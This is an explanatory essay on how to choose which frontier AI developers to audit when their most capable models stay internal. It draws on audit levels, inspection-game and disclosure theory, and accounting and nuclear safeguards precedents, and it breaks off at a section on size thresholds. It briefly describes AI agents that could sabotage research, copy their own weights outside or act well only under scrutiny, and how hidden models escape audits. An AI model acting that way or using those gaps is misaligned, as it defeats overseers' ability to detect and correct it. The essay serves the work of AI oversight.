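# How to choose which AI developers to audit for safety when their most capable systems are unreleased

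## What has to be chosen, and what is missing when a system is unreleased

Companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI train general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code and can work through long tasks with little supervision. Their staff often use a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can. In an external safety audit, an independent body checks what a company claims and does about safety, using information the company has not published. Few people have the skills for this work, so someone has to decide which companies to audit first and which models to examine at each. The decision is harder because the most capable models are often not the most visible ones.

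The companies to choose from are frontier developers, which train general-purpose models that perform at or near the state of the art. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at one year behind the state of the art, and legislators use their own thresholds.

### Audits and evaluations

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software, or whether it lies when lying would benefit it. An audit checks a company's claims and practices, and may use such tests to do so. Suppose a developer says it tested its newest model for dangerous abilities before its engineers began using it, and found none. An evaluator can repeat the tests, but an auditor also has to establish that the tested model is the one the engineers use, that the testing came first, and that the company has no stronger model it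 didn't disclose. This last requirement is called completeness. For unreleased models it can matter more than any test score, because evaluators can't test a model they don't know about.

Brundage and colleagues use the words a little differently. Verification means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. Evaluation means any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it. An audit does both, with deep access to non-public information. They write that frontier AI auditing does not yet exist by that standard. They nonetheless count a 2025 review among the first audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. In that review, METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

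The levels matter because choosing which developers to audit also involves choosing how closely to examine each one. At the low levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which nobody can yet do. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier AI generally. For the developers closest to the state of the art, they recommend the second level, where the auditor examines more of the company and takes fewer of its statements on trust.

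### Who chooses, and among what

A selector can pick a model, an event or a company to audit, and METR worked on all three in 2026. It examined two individual models before their release, and published its evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate. METR had already described, in July, what access an outside investigator of such an event might need. An audit that starts from an incident, a warning or a complaint is called a for-cause audit. METR's Frontier Risk Report looked at companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access for that work to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to information about how these companies use them.

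Whether to audit a single model or the whole company matters a good deal when systems are unreleased, because checks on a single model normally take place at release, and a model kept inside the company is not released. METR concluded that periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising for risks from misaligned AI than the usual check on one model at its public launch. METR was describing its own project to its supporters, so its conclusion should carry somewhat less weight, but Brundage and colleagues reach a similar view for a different reason. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor draws conclusions about a whole organisation from one component examined in isolation. For example, a model may pass every test while the company stores it badly or gives it too much freedom.

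Four parties can choose which developers are audited. A legislator sets a cut-off in advance, and certain duties apply to any developer above it. A regulator applies that rule to particular cases and can, for example, exempt a company that the cut-off covers by mistake. An auditor chooses among the developers willing to let it in. Without a legal duty, the developer decides whether to admit an auditor, which model to give it access to, when, and on what terms.

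At present, audits depend mostly on the developer's choice. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI before founding AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, told *Fortune* that companies "kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must obtain independent external evaluations, but only where they can find qualified assessors. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

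Customers, insurers and investors might press developers to accept audits, and Kahn describes how Brundage hopes each group will do so. This pressure is weakest on developers that keep their most capable systems unreleased, where it would be most useful. A company that sells nothing has no customers to demand an audit, and Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that does not prioritise outside deployment.

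Outsiders may not learn which developers the auditors chose. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy of limiting information about non-public models, including which developer METR is working with, to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. Developers would be unlikely to grant access without a promise of this kind. But it means that a second auditor choosing a developer may not know that the first is already working with it.

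### Why someone has to choose

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations specialising in safety evaluation probably had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. They based this on public information, which put roughly 21 to 50 people at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by AI systems, and over 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had substantially fewer resources. The three counts add up to about 140 to 170 people, not all of whom examine companies. The estimate is rough, and several of the people who made it work for the organisations it covers, but the profession would be small even if the true number were twice as high.

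Each examination also takes skilled people a lot of time. In 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and a similar exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks. Both examined only one kind of safeguard. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors who test models before release rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days.

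Money has since become less of a constraint, at least for one organisation. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use around $5 million well in 2026. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. That money will also pay for research on AI capabilities and the study of incidents, so only part of it will fund assessments of companies. More funding also cannot quickly increase the number of people who know both the technology and auditing. Kahn observes that the few who do often receive lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

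Even if a law required every developer to be audited, someone would still have to choose which ones to audit in depth. Brundage and colleagues write that outside organisations could not immediately meet the demand if all frontier developers asked for the highest level of assurance, although broad coverage at the lower levels is probably achievable. They also warn that demand beyond what auditors can supply encourages corner-cutting.

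Brundage and colleagues name two factors in how assessors now choose: the expected risk of a system and the learning value of the work, for instance whether it would allow the assessor to try out a new kind of access. The two factors can favour different developers. An assessor can learn a great deal from a developer that opens its internal records for the first time, even if its models are safe, but little from a secretive developer with dangerous models, because the assessor will not get access. Learning value therefore tends to favour cooperative developers. Expected risk does not have this bias, but an assessor needs evidence to estimate it, and much of the evidence about a released model comes from the public.

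### What public use tells an auditor

Deployment data is the evidence produced by a system's use outside the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to that organisation. The table compares deployment data with the evidence that remains under internal deployment.

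| What outside use supplies | What is left when only the developer uses the model |
|---|---|
| A name and a release date | The developer's word that the model exists, if it gives it |
| Scores from independent testers | The developer's own tests, which may come after staff have begun to use the model |
| Attempts by outsiders to get round the safeguards | No such attempts, and perhaps different safeguards |
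| Reports of misuse by customers | Possible misuse by employees, which only the company is placed to notice |
| Failures that users notice and publish | Failures that staff notice and may record |
| A product whose tools and limits anyone can try out | Permissions within the company's own computers and code, invisible from outside |

The right-hand column is partly conjecture. Stix and colleagues call their comparison speculative and say there is no public evidence about what permissions internal systems have. But they give reasons to expect real differences. Companies do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. If such a model powers a tool for staff, they can use abilities that the public version withholds. Safeguards also often make a model less useful, so companies are under pressure to weaken them where no customer or journalist will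 see the result. And a company that skips systematic testing may discover a model's dangerous abilities only when something goes wrong during use.

The row on permissions, unlike the others, concerns a risk that outside use may never create. Stix and colleagues divide permissions into access, writing and execution. An internal system might read the company's secret methods and safety-monitoring code, and write most of the code that trains the next model. It might also put its changes into effect without a human engineer's approval, if engineers can no longer keep up with the volume. A customer's chatbot has none of these permissions, so even complete data on a model's public deployment would not be enough to judge how dangerous the same model is inside the company.

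Evidence of failures comes from very different sources when a system is unreleased. Brundage and colleagues could check their list of risks against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue. For its study of misbehaving agents, METR had to combine public reports, such as companies' system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and safeguards), with incidents that companies had disclosed to it privately and cheating that it had seen in its own tests. When an auditor uses such a collection to compare developers, the company that reports the most incidents looks worst.

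Developers hold data that could substitute for evidence from public use. Mediasat's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, its most powerful AI model* (2026) reports that alerts of serious misbehaviour fell by almost 80 per cent when Google's own programmers worked with the model. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from real internal work. But an auditor cannot use the percentage alone to decide whether to audit Google before or after another developer. The auditor would also need the number of alerts, the definition of "serious" and an estimate of what the monitor missed.

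### Why a model matters before its release

These difficulties would matter little if an unreleased model could do no harm. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, argues that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it internally, can endanger people who aren't its customers. Manufacturers test cars and toys before sale because the main danger is to the buyer, and testing an AI model just before release rests on the same assumption. The paper gives three ways in which a model could cause harm before then.

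- **Theft.** A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who steals them can put the model to harmful use, whether or not the company ever planned a release.
- **Misuse by insiders.** Employees could turn a powerful model to their own ends, ideological or practical, in secret. A test that takes place after internal use has begun comes too late to prevent this.
- **Agents with unintended goals.** An AI agent working inside the company could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or try to win over human supporters. METR adds that this could happen even during training.

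The risk of theft lasts for as long as a company keeps the model's weights, whereas the company can end misuse by customers by withdrawing the model and end the dangers of internal use by stopping that use. By METR's argument, auditors should therefore examine a developer no later than the end of training, and perhaps earlier for misaligned agents. METR itself asks developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and to secure the weights of one model before building a stronger one.

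METR's paper shows what could happen but does not estimate how likely it is, so it cannot be used to rank developers. It does indicate what a ranking would need to consider about each company: how well it guards its weights, who can use its strongest models unobserved, and what its agents may do without supervision. Testing a model's abilities will not reveal these. METR concedes that testing before release prevents many harms and should continue, and that secrecy about a model gives some protection against theft. Audits could weaken that protection, because each outside body with access is another possible source of leaks. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though only for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

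Stix and colleagues add reasons why companies might keep their best systems in-house for longer. A system able to do the work of AI researchers, the scarcest and most expensive staff these companies have, could be worth more doing that work than being sold as a product. And if the first company to build a vastly more capable system takes most of the market, companies have a reason not to sell access to its precursors, because doing so helps competitors catch up. They expected a growing number of systems to stay in-house, some possibly for as long as they are in use.

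The evidence available in April 2025 was thin. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Meta used a tool called TestGen-LLM only on its own platforms. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared, the company had a model that was as capable. These cases show that delays of many months occur, but not that companies withhold their best models for good. Public evidence could not easily show that, because a model that nobody announces leaves no public trace. Sometimes the public knows a model's name but little else. Google's chief executive had said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026, and Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that it was still unreleased in September.

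### Degrees of release

Release was often partial in 2026, although the table above treats it as yes or no. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported that in April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model up to then, but declined to make it generally available. Anthropic withheld it because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Access went to members of a programme for defending important software, which Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 further organisations. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws before the public knew it existed.

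Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Auditors, like anyone else, could read what Anthropic had tested, but hardly anyone could repeat the tests. Anthropic's partners were learning from actual use of the model, but outsiders would receive those lessons largely through Anthropic, which had promised to share them.

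A model of the same class reached the public on June 9, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Its sibling, Mythos 5, went only to vetted partners. According to the release history in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 later became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations after export controls had ended and the government had approved. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as the same model with different safeguards. If so, "released" describes a configuration as much as a model. An auditor can learn a lot from public use of Fable 5.1 about how the shared model handles everyday work, but much less about what happens when the model answers the dangerous requests that Fable 5.1 declines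 or passes on.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a shorter restricted period. Google presented it on October 28 and gave access only to selected cybersecurity specialists, with more to follow from its Fairwind Program, which has 650 partners according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. By then, Google's teams had seen the model run for days at a time on difficult engineering problems. Mediasat adds that Google takes part in a voluntary US government programme for testing models before release, so the government could have evidence that the public lacked. Full technical documentation was still missing, according to Playtech's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. In November, Google opened Carbon to subscribers of its most expensive plan and to paying developers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. Carbon's predecessor,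 Gemini 4 Argon, had also come out in steps, first on September 30 and more widely on October 13, according to Playtech.

For those weeks, Google's rank among developers depended on whether the ranking included restricted models. Carbon, which was restricted, led the index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis with 59 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Argon, which was public, scored 50 in the comparison that Google DeepMind published. An auditor who considered only Google's public models would have ranked it third of the three developers, at a time when its own engineers were working with the highest-scoring model.

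## What the theory and practice of inspection say about choosing whom to audit

A ranking of developers by the scores of their models would not settle whom to audit first, even if it included every restricted model. The highest-scoring model may be in careful hands, and a weaker one may have a fault that an auditor would find in a week. A selector with few staff wants each week of their work to prevent as much harm as possible, which suggests a simple rule:

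priority = (chance of a serious unaddressed risk × harm × chance that the audit finds and fixes it) ÷ cost of the audit

This example uses three hypothetical developers and scores harm from 0 to 100. A unit of cost might stand for $250,000, based on loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues. They put the cost of an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest of their four levels, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the two highest.

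| Developer | Chance of a serious unaddressed risk | Harm | Chance that the audit finds and fixes it | Cost | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, well documented | 0.05 | 100 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.0 |
| B, partly documented | 0.10 | 100 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| C, silent | 0.05 to 0.30 | 80 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.24 to 1.44 |

B ranks above A because it is twice as likely to have a serious problem, which outweighs the greater difficulty and cost of auditing it. C ranks last if its chance of a serious problem is 0.05 and first if it is 0.30. It overtakes A at about 0.21 and B at about 0.26, and nobody outside C knows the true figure.

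Suppose the selector thinks C's chance is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.30. The average is 0.175, which gives C a priority of 0.84 and puts it last. Learning the true figure would change the decision only if that figure is 0.30. In that case, spending 5 units on an audit of C would prevent 7.2 units of harm, compared with 6.25 if the selector spent them on developers like B. This gain of 0.95 arises half the time, so learning the figure would prevent 0.475 units of harm on average. Preventing that much harm by auditing developers like B would cost 0.38 units, or about $95,000 at $250,000 a unit. That amount would justify a short inquiry into C but not a long one.

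Better access would be worth much more. If C opened its records and the chance of finding and fixing a problem rose from 0.3 to 0.5, its average priority would be 1.4, and it would come first even though its true risk was still unknown. A drawback of the rule is therefore that a developer can move itself down the list by being hard to audit. The estimates of harm are at least as shaky as those of chance. If C's harm were 160 instead of 80, it would lead the list on average, and few people would claim to know the harm from an unseen system to within a factor of two.

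### Deterrence, and what a hidden model does to it

The rule counts only the harm that an audit prevents at the audited developer, but the prospect of an audit may also change what other developers do. Game theorists have studied this effect since the 1960s, beginning with arms control. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks someone who would gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the theory's later uses, including accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

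Suppose that a developer would gain g by hiding a dangerous system. It expects an audit with probability q. An audit uncovers the system with probability d, and discovery brings a penalty F. The expected penalty is q × d × F, so hiding doesn't pay if

q ≥ g ÷ (d × F)

If a developer would gain 2 from a violation, an audit has a 0.8 chance of detecting it, and the penalty is 10, the developer must expect an audit with a probability of at least 2 ÷ (0.8 × 10), or 0.25, to be deterred. An auditor could deter all developers in this position by auditing a random quarter of them each year.

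Suppose the developer leaves the system off the list of models it gives the auditor, and the detection chance falls to 0.1. The required audit probability becomes 2 ÷ 1 = 2, which is impossible. Even if an audit were certain, the developer would expect a penalty of only 1 for a gain of 2. With these figures, whenever the detection chance is below 0.2, the gain from hiding the system exceeds the expected penalty, regardless of how often the developer is audited.

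*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to firms that handle personal data. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and notices a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a particular deficient control is 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three yearly audits. The analysis concludes that better detection, or a better choice of what to inspect, does more than adding auditors. These figures hold only if the list of controls is complete. If the deficiency is in a twenty-first control that the firm never mentioned, the chance of catching it is zero over all three audits.

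AI auditors are in roughly this position today. Brundage and colleagues write that audits at their two lower levels cannot detect undisclosed systems or training runs. At the third level, which they consider very difficult at present, auditors could detect major undisclosed runs, but only with adequate compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing power closely enough to confirm what it was used for. Unless an employee talks, then, d is close to zero for a well-hidden model at the levels they recommend for general use, and more frequent audits of the same kind would not help.

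A larger penalty does not reduce hiding when the auditor also weighs costs against benefits, although in the example a penalty of 20 would be just enough to deter it if audits were certain. Suppose an audit costs the auditor 4 and catching a hidden system is worth 50. With a detection chance of 0.8, auditing is worth its cost only if at least one developer in ten is hiding something. If fewer hide, the auditor stops auditing, and hiding becomes attractive again. The share of developers hiding something therefore settles at one in ten, whatever the penalty. Doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 only halves the audit probability, from 0.25 to 0.125.

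*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in its model of a solver and an auditor. It cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts, so penalties are probably of some use. An auditor can avoid the paradox by publicly committing to an audit rate and keeping to it even when nobody seems to be cheating.

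The theory assumes that the inspector chooses q, but most audits of AI developers need the developer's consent, and the penalty is mostly damage to the developer's reputation. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as standards for financial auditors already provide. This would at least penalize refusal, but it would not affect a company that grants access to everything on an incomplete list.

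### Why some audits should be random

If a selector followed the ranking rule strictly, developers could predict its choices. With, say, ten developers and enough staff for four audits a year, the top four would always be audited, and the other six would in theory have no reason to behave. If the selector instead audits the top two and draws two more by lot from the remaining eight, each of the eight faces a probability of 0.25, which is what the example above requires. However, the third- and fourth-ranked developers will usually escape an audit that year. With three ranked audits and one random one, the probability for the other seven is only 0.14, which is too low.

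*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for AI agents that might collude. Some audits follow when monitoring crosses a threshold, and others come at random, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, since companies can plan around a threshold at least as well as AI agents can.

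Random audits also help correct the ranking. A selector who audits only suspicious developers never learns how often unsuspicious ones have serious problems, and so can't narrow a range like C's. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* includes a hidden random review of unflagged outputs so that missed errors can still be found. With only a handful of frontier developers, the selector would learn slowly. Even if each unsuspicious developer had a 0.30 chance of a serious problem and audits never missed one, two random audits would find nothing about half the time.

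Random selection is more useful within a company than among companies, because there is much more to choose from. An auditor can pick training runs, days of internal use or records of safety decisions at random. Brundage and colleagues include random sampling of logs among their safeguards against selective disclosure, and unannounced inspections at their highest level. Auditors need prior consent or legal power to do any of this. A lottery among companies that volunteer deters only those companies, and a random sample of logs will miss any system whose logs the company keeps elsewhere.

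### Whether silence is bad news

Developer C's silence caused the uncertainty in the example. According to a well-known argument in economics, the selector shouldn't be uncertain at all, because silence implies the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose five developers have safety grades from 1 to 5, where 5 is the safest. If all are silent, outsiders assume the average, 3, so the developer with grade 5 gains by proving its grade. Once it does, the average of the silent developers falls to 2.5, so those with grades 4 and 3 want to prove theirs too, and then the one with grade 2. Only the developer with grade 1 has no reason to disclose.

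Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, call this process "unraveling" and list eight assumptions behind it. Applied to unreleased AI systems, the argument needs roughly these premises:

1. The developer knows how dangerous its unreleased systems are.
2. Outsiders know that the developer has this information.
3. Disclosing it costs nothing.
4. Outsiders can verify what the developer discloses.
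5. The developer gains when outsiders think its systems are safer.
6. Outsiders know how dangerous such systems can be, and draw the right conclusion from silence.
7. Therefore every developer except the most dangerous will disclose, and silence identifies the most dangerous.

The argument is valid as an idealisation, but most of its premises are doubtful for AI. Perhaps the most serious problem is that it requires claims to be verifiable. If outsiders can't check a claim that an internal system is safe, a careless developer can make the same claim as a careful one, and the selector can't tell them apart by whether they make it or stay silent. An audit would verify the claim, but the selector has to choose whom to audit before seeing the results.

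A developer may also not know how dangerous its own system is. Tests cost money, and a company that has not run them has no findings to conceal. A legal duty to disclose can discourage testing further. Dranove and Jin describe models by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) and by Shavell (1994) in which sellers who must disclose their findings collect less information. A drug company, for example, might limit its studies of side effects. An AI company required to publish every test of its internal models might likewise run fewer tests, and a selector would then be wrong to take a short list of findings as reassurance.

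A developer that discloses nothing may have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the earnings, because investors can't be sure the managers have it. A manager with bad news can therefore pass for one with no news. Outsiders can be even less sure about an unreleased AI system, because they may not know whether it exists.

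Suppose that 40 of 100 developers have a powerful unreleased system and that half of these systems are dangerous. The 20 developers with safe systems announce them, while the 20 with dangerous systems and the 60 with no such system stay silent. Of the 80 silent developers, 25 per cent are hiding a dangerous system. That is only slightly above the 20 per cent for all developers, so silence is weak evidence of danger. But if 90 of the 100 have such a system, and half are again dangerous, 45 developers announce a safe system and 55 stay silent. Now 45 of those 55, or 82 per cent, are hiding a dangerous system. The weight a selector should give to silence therefore depends almost entirely on how sure the selector is that the developer has a powerful unreleased system.

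Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology* reaches the corresponding result for financial risk. In its model, informed managers reveal low risks and withhold high ones, and disclosure increases with the probability that a manager is informed. A selector could apply this by asking every developer a direct question, such as whether its staff use any system more capable than its best public one. A developer that didn't answer could not excuse its silence by saying it had nothing to report, so its silence would be much more suspicious than silence in general. A company could also later be held to account for a false "no".

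Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets or help thieves. In models by Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), a cost of disclosure makes everyone below some level of quality stay silent, so the silent group includes middling developers as well as the worst. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) adds a version in which the information is exact but grows old. If certification costs anything, only holders of sufficiently fresh observations pay for it. A developer whose last thorough test predates several rounds of further training might therefore stay silent because the result is old, not because it was bad, and that may also justify an audit.

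The original argument concerns a seller whose motive to disclose is that customers pay more for quality, so it doesn't cover a developer that sells nothing. Even sellers may all prefer to stay silent. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because disclosure would have reduced demand for the whole industry. AI developers could reason similarly about evidence that internal systems in general are hard to control.

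The public also often fails to draw the conclusion that the theory predicts. Restaurants have usually not shown their hygiene reports until regulators compelled them, and diners have kept coming. A professional selector should do better than a diner, but still needs some idea of how dangerous unreleased systems can be, which secrecy hides. The selector would also have to judge each risk separately, because a developer might prove that it guards its model weights well but say nothing about what its agents may do unsupervised.

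So a selector should raise its estimate of risk when a developer is silent, but how much depends on the case. The selector would be justified in moving its estimate for C towards 0.30 if it had reason to believe that C has a powerful internal system, but silence from a company that probably has no such system would not justify that increase.

### When disclosure attracts audits

The opposite mistake is to keep auditing the developers that disclose most, just because they have given auditors something to examine. The ranking rule makes this more likely, because good records raise a developer's priority by making an audit cheaper and more likely to succeed. If A had C's poor records, with a find-and-fix chance of 0.3 and a cost of 5, its priority would be 0.30 instead of 1.0, even though its actual risk would be the same.

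Disclosing a problem has a stronger effect. If B reports that one of its safeguards failed, and the selector raises B's chance of a serious risk from 0.10 to 0.15, B's priority becomes 1.875, which is higher than C's even in the worst case. The selector may be right to audit B that year. But C will see that B's disclosure led to an audit. If audits are a burden, C will have a reason to report less, and the selector will have less evidence for its ranking. Media backlash against reports of safety incidents already gives developers a reason to obscure them, according to Brundage and colleagues.

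How serious this is depends on whether developers see an audit as a punishment. Some may welcome one, because a favourable result could help them in a lawsuit by showing that they followed good practice. For those that don't, a selector could first rank developers by risk alone, and consider cost and the chance of success only when deciding how to conduct each audit. This removes the advantage of being obstructive but spends more effort on audits that achieve little. Alternatively, the selector could treat a self-reported problem as grounds for a narrow check of that problem, without moving the company up the list for a full audit. Or it could promise lighter routine checks to companies that open themselves to scrutiny.

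Rewards for openness can backfire. Dranove and Jin discuss evidence that public report cards on hospitals encouraged providers to avoid the sickest patients, which improved the scores and may have harmed patients. They also describe a model in which firms invest in the aspect of quality they must disclose and cut back on others. A selector who gives developers credit for publishing tests should expect them to publish more, including some they already thought they would pass.

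### How the United States inspects accounting firms

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has to make a similar choice every year. Congress created it after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a body like it to oversee AI auditors.

The board selects in two stages. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, it inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 issuers (companies with publicly traded securities) every year, and other firms at least once every three years, with a few exceptions. Its inspectors then choose which of a firm's audits to examine. According to the PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*, they choose most of them based on an internal evaluation of which audits have a heightened risk of material misstatement, and the rest at random. Inspectors also concentrate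 on complex areas and those where deficiencies recur. The firm cannot limit or influence the selection.

This is close to what the theory recommends. Size decides how often inspectors come, but every firm has some chance of inspection, and a firm can't steer inspectors towards its best work. The frequency of visits alone can mislead, because inspectors check only some of a firm's audits. If they visited a small firm once in three years and looked at one in ten of its audits, any particular audit would have a one in thirty chance of being inspected each year. That is far below the 0.25 in the earlier example, and would be too low to deter poor work unless the penalty were very large or the inspectors were very good at spotting risky audits.

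AI audits could also separate frequency from content. Every frontier developer would be audited at some minimum interval, and auditors would use risk estimates to decide what to examine. It is also worth copying the PCAOB's practice of keeping its criticisms of a firm's quality-control system out of the public report if the firm corrects the defects within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to cooperate after a bad finding, but it leaves the public uninformed in the meantime.

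Inspectors of AI developers would not have a list like the one the PCAOB chooses from. An audit of a public company ends in a published opinion, so the PCAOB can know which audits a firm has completed, but nobody publishes a list of the models inside AI companies. The number of clients is also a better guide to the harm a bad accounting firm can do than the number of customers is to the harm an AI developer can do. Under a similar rule, a developer with one powerful internal system and no customers would get the longest interval between inspections. Legal thresholds based on size can also miss such companies, for other reasons.

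Another difference is timing. The PCAOB examines completed work, but an AI auditor who waits until a model is finished may arrive after staff have begun to use it. The PCAOB also inspects auditors rather than the companies that might do harm. Its inspectors see the auditor's records and the audited company's public disclosures, but have no direct access to that company's management or books. The board warns that its reports are not an overall rating of an audit firm and give no assurance that work they don't mention is free of deficiencies. Ranking AI developers by the number of faults in past audit reports would misuse those reports in the way the PCAOB warns against.

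### Nuclear safeguards and undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had to deal with the problem of a missing list. It checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert material from peaceful programmes to weapons. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. A declaration is incorrect if a declared site holds less uranium than the state reported, and incomplete if the state has another site that it never mentioned.

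For two decades the IAEA concentrated on checking that what states declared was correct. Richard Hooper, who managed the later reform, wrote for the agency (2003) that inspectors tacitly assumed a state's first report was complete. In 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) notes that Iraqi officials and scientists had built it despite "comprehensive" safeguards. The agency already had the legal right to look for undeclared material. Negotiators of the original model agreement had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a state reported. But the agency had not made a practice of looking for undeclared material, and it lacked some of the tools to do so.

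Hooper describes the changes that followed. Under the Additional Protocol, whose model text the agency's board approved in 1997, states report on their whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, and on related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples beyond declared locations. Analysts compare the state's declaration with trade journals, satellite images and information from third parties. They check, for example, whether its imports and production of nuclear material match the programme it has described. They also now draw conclusions about the state as a whole rather than facility by facility.

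An AI auditor could borrow most of this method. The developer would declare all its models above some level of capability, where they run and who uses them. The auditor would compare the declaration with purchases of computing power, records of training runs, interviews and the accounts of former employees. If a company's chips were busy for three months and no model on its list could account for the work, the auditor could ask what the chips were used for. Because the comparison covers the whole company, it would be a sensible first step at every developer, before the selector decides where to send people for months. In the ranking example, this is the inquiry that narrows C's range.

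Hooper also reports that verification is hard without cooperation. South Africa cooperated closely with the agency, and after a long and difficult process inspectors verified that its first declaration was complete. North Korea cooperated well at first but much less as problems appeared, and in 2003 the agency still could not conclude whether its declaration was complete. Inspectors sometimes needed access to people and places that the agreements did not legally require states to provide.

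The safeguards system is a precedent for rewarding openness. Once the agency has concluded that a state's declaration is complete, it can reduce some routine checks. For such states, it extended its target time for detecting the diversion of plutonium in spent fuel from three months to one year, on the reasoning that a state with no secret processing plant couldn't quickly turn that material into a weapon. An AI auditor could similarly accept longer intervals between checks at a developer once it had verified the developer's list, but not on the basis of disclosure alone.

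But the system also has a gap that AI rules could easily reproduce. In 2003 about 120 states had, or were about to have, a protocol that suspended most inspection provisions because they had declared very little nuclear material. As Hooper points out, this exemption is justified only if their declarations are complete. A developer could likewise avoid audits by declaring itself too small or its internal models too weak, and auditors would never visit to check whether that was true.

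The differences between uranium and software limit the comparison. Enriching uranium takes specialised equipment and leaves traces that inspectors can sample, whereas copying a model leaves no trace outside the company's computers. The nearest physical evidence is computing power, and Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower levels will largely have to trust companies' claims about it. Even perfect records of large training runs could miss a dangerous variant of a declared model, since a company can remove safeguards with far less computation than the original training took. Treaties also define nuclear material precisely, but there is no settled definition of when a modified model becomes a new one that belongs on the list.

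Finally, the agency's inspectors work under treaties that bind the state. When North Korea refused access to two additional sites in 1993, the agency's board reported it to the United Nations Security Council. An AI auditor whose access rests on a contract has no comparable body to report a refusal to, and may lose that access by pressing for a complete list.

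## Selection by size: computing power, revenue and spending

A law can give auditors powers that a contract cannot, but legislators have to decide in advance which developers it covers. They have no list of the models inside AI companies, so they mostly use size. Outsiders can look for signs of size earlier than most other evidence about unreleased systems, because a developer needs chips, electricity and money months before it has a model to test. Other companies supply most of these, so they are hard to hide completely.

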